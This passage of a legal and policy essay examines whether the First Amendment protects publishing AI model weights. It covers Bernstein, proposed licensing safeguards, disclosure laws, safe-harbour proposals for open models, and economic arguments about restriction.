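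The appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and the judges found that cryptographers use it to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that an official could stop speech before it happened. US courts distrust prior restraints because officials can use them to silence critics and people censor themselves to stay on good terms with the licensing office. The judges saw signs that this was already happening in cryptography.

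The majority kept the ruling narrow, though, writing, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool, since most people who want it have no interest in reading it.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but that panel never ruled. Some accounts say that the two sides settled, but in a 2002 brief, *Plaintiff’s Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, Bernstein was still arguing that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The 1999 opinion has no legal force, but other appeals courts adopted much of its reasoning. In 2001 one of them accepted that a program for decoding DVDs was speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

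Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that even the reasoning in *Bernstein* does not protect weights. Programmers read source code, but nobody can learn what a model does by reading billions of numbers. Weights are more like object code, the machine-readable version of a program, which the Ninth Circuit left out of its ruling. The difference in scale helps his case. Snuffle, the encryption program at issue in *Bernstein*, fits on fewer than four printed pages, while the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes.

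He considers the objection that weights are a kind of scientific data, like a seismograph's raw output, and replies that people mostly use them to run a model. This is true of most users but not of researchers who study weights to learn how a model works. He also concedes that people may have a right to use a model, just as the government could not ban a video game, but notes that most people can do so through a hosted service. A hosted service does not help someone who needs to alter the model or keep data off another company's servers.

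Others see a much broader free-speech right. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) told NTIA that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict open models. Coin Center's *Software is Speech* (2026) argues that the government may not require people who only publish software and data to get a licence or even register. On that view, parts of New York's disclosure law might be vulnerable too. But in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, scholars who disagreed about the merits of SB 1047 agreed that the free-speech case against it was "quite weak".

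Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is a separate question from whether it protects the model's weights, because the answers look more like speech. The first court to face the question said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to decide it, and the parties later settled (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*).

Free-speech law is a weak explanation for what governments did. Britain and the EU have no First Amendment, and neither adopted a general mandate. In the United States, NTIA noted the free-speech argument but based its advice on evidence, and Newsom's veto message did not rely on the argument. Members of Congress proposed licensing again in 2026, although the law had not become any clearer.

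### What a licensing law would need

The Ninth Circuit judged the encryption rules by three safeguards that the Supreme Court had set out in a 1965 case about film censorship:

- The government may hold up publication only for a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
- The government must go to court to stop the publication, and must prove its case there.

The encryption rules failed. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but no time limit applied once they referred it to the president, and courts could not review the final decision.

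In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) add clear standards for approval and refusal. They think weights are probably not speech, but advise legislators to draft as though they were. The safeguards might be unnecessary if a court found the law content-neutral, meaning it does not single out particular ideas or subjects. But a court might find the law content-based, because a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon depends on the content of the model's answers. The government would then have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

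Mark and Scher think it could do so for weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an organisation from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect judges to be more sceptical about AI systems escaping human control, which is a more abstract danger.

An outright order against publication would need much stronger proof. Mark and Scher's main example is from 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material. A court order against posting weights could likewise become pointless if someone abroad posted them first.

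The third safeguard, which would make the government prove that a model was dangerous, is the hardest to reconcile with the stricter licensing proposals. MIRI and others wanted developers to prove that a model was safe. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill had a 60-day limit and a right of appeal, but applicants still had to satisfy the agency's criteria. A law could instead keep the weights private for a short period while officials tested the model and either allowed its publication or asked a judge to block it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) also recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme, whether or not weights count as speech.

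### Milder rules and the return of licensing

Disclosure and testing rules let politicians respond to AI risks without deciding who may publish a model. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed a law that mostly requires disclosure. British ministers relied on voluntary testing, and the EU required developers to manage risks. The idea that such rules took the place of access mandates fits the places where duties passed, but this is weak evidence, since any rule that passes can look like the milder alternative to one that did not. The idea explains little in the EU, where none of the main negotiating positions had included a requirement to keep weights private.

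Milder rules for developers do not always reduce the total burden of regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that regulating how people use AI can be as onerous as regulating the models, and often more so, because the burden moves to the many businesses that use them.

Thin evidence of danger and the availability of milder rules explain most of why governments did not mandate structured access up to 2024. If governments chose milder rules because the danger still seemed remote, stronger bills should return once it seemed close, which is roughly what happened in 2026, after closed models proved able to break into real systems. Competition with China is needed to explain why the White House put closed models under review and exempted open ones.

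### Safe harbours and the current case for restriction

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect companies from some kind of liability if they met certain conditions. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, a company that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

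The regular schedule is meant to let developers plan around American open models, which they cannot do when each release is a one-off. They turn instead to Chinese models, which tests have found much easier to trick into unsafe behaviour. Like the licensing plans, the proposal would require a model to pass a test before publication. But if models often failed, developers could not rely on the schedule, and a company that wanted to keep its weights private would have a reason to want its model to fail.

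Hedlin instead wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, with payment only on delivery. He also thinks China would take American proposals on open-model safety more seriously if the United States had frontier open models subject to the same rules.

Supporters of restriction can accept much of this for models behind the frontier. They still argue that frontier models need control because users can remove a published model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Mark and Scher would allow a frontier model's release, hosted or open, only when the government can assure the public that the model is safe.

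There is also an economic argument for restriction. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that open models discourage investment in frontier models because a company cannot recover its costs if a free copy soon follows. Stout replies that customers will keep paying for the best models if they are worth the price, and that switching to free ones is ordinary competition. Even if Ball is right, some supporters of restrictions would not consider slower investment a harm, because they also want AI development to slow down.
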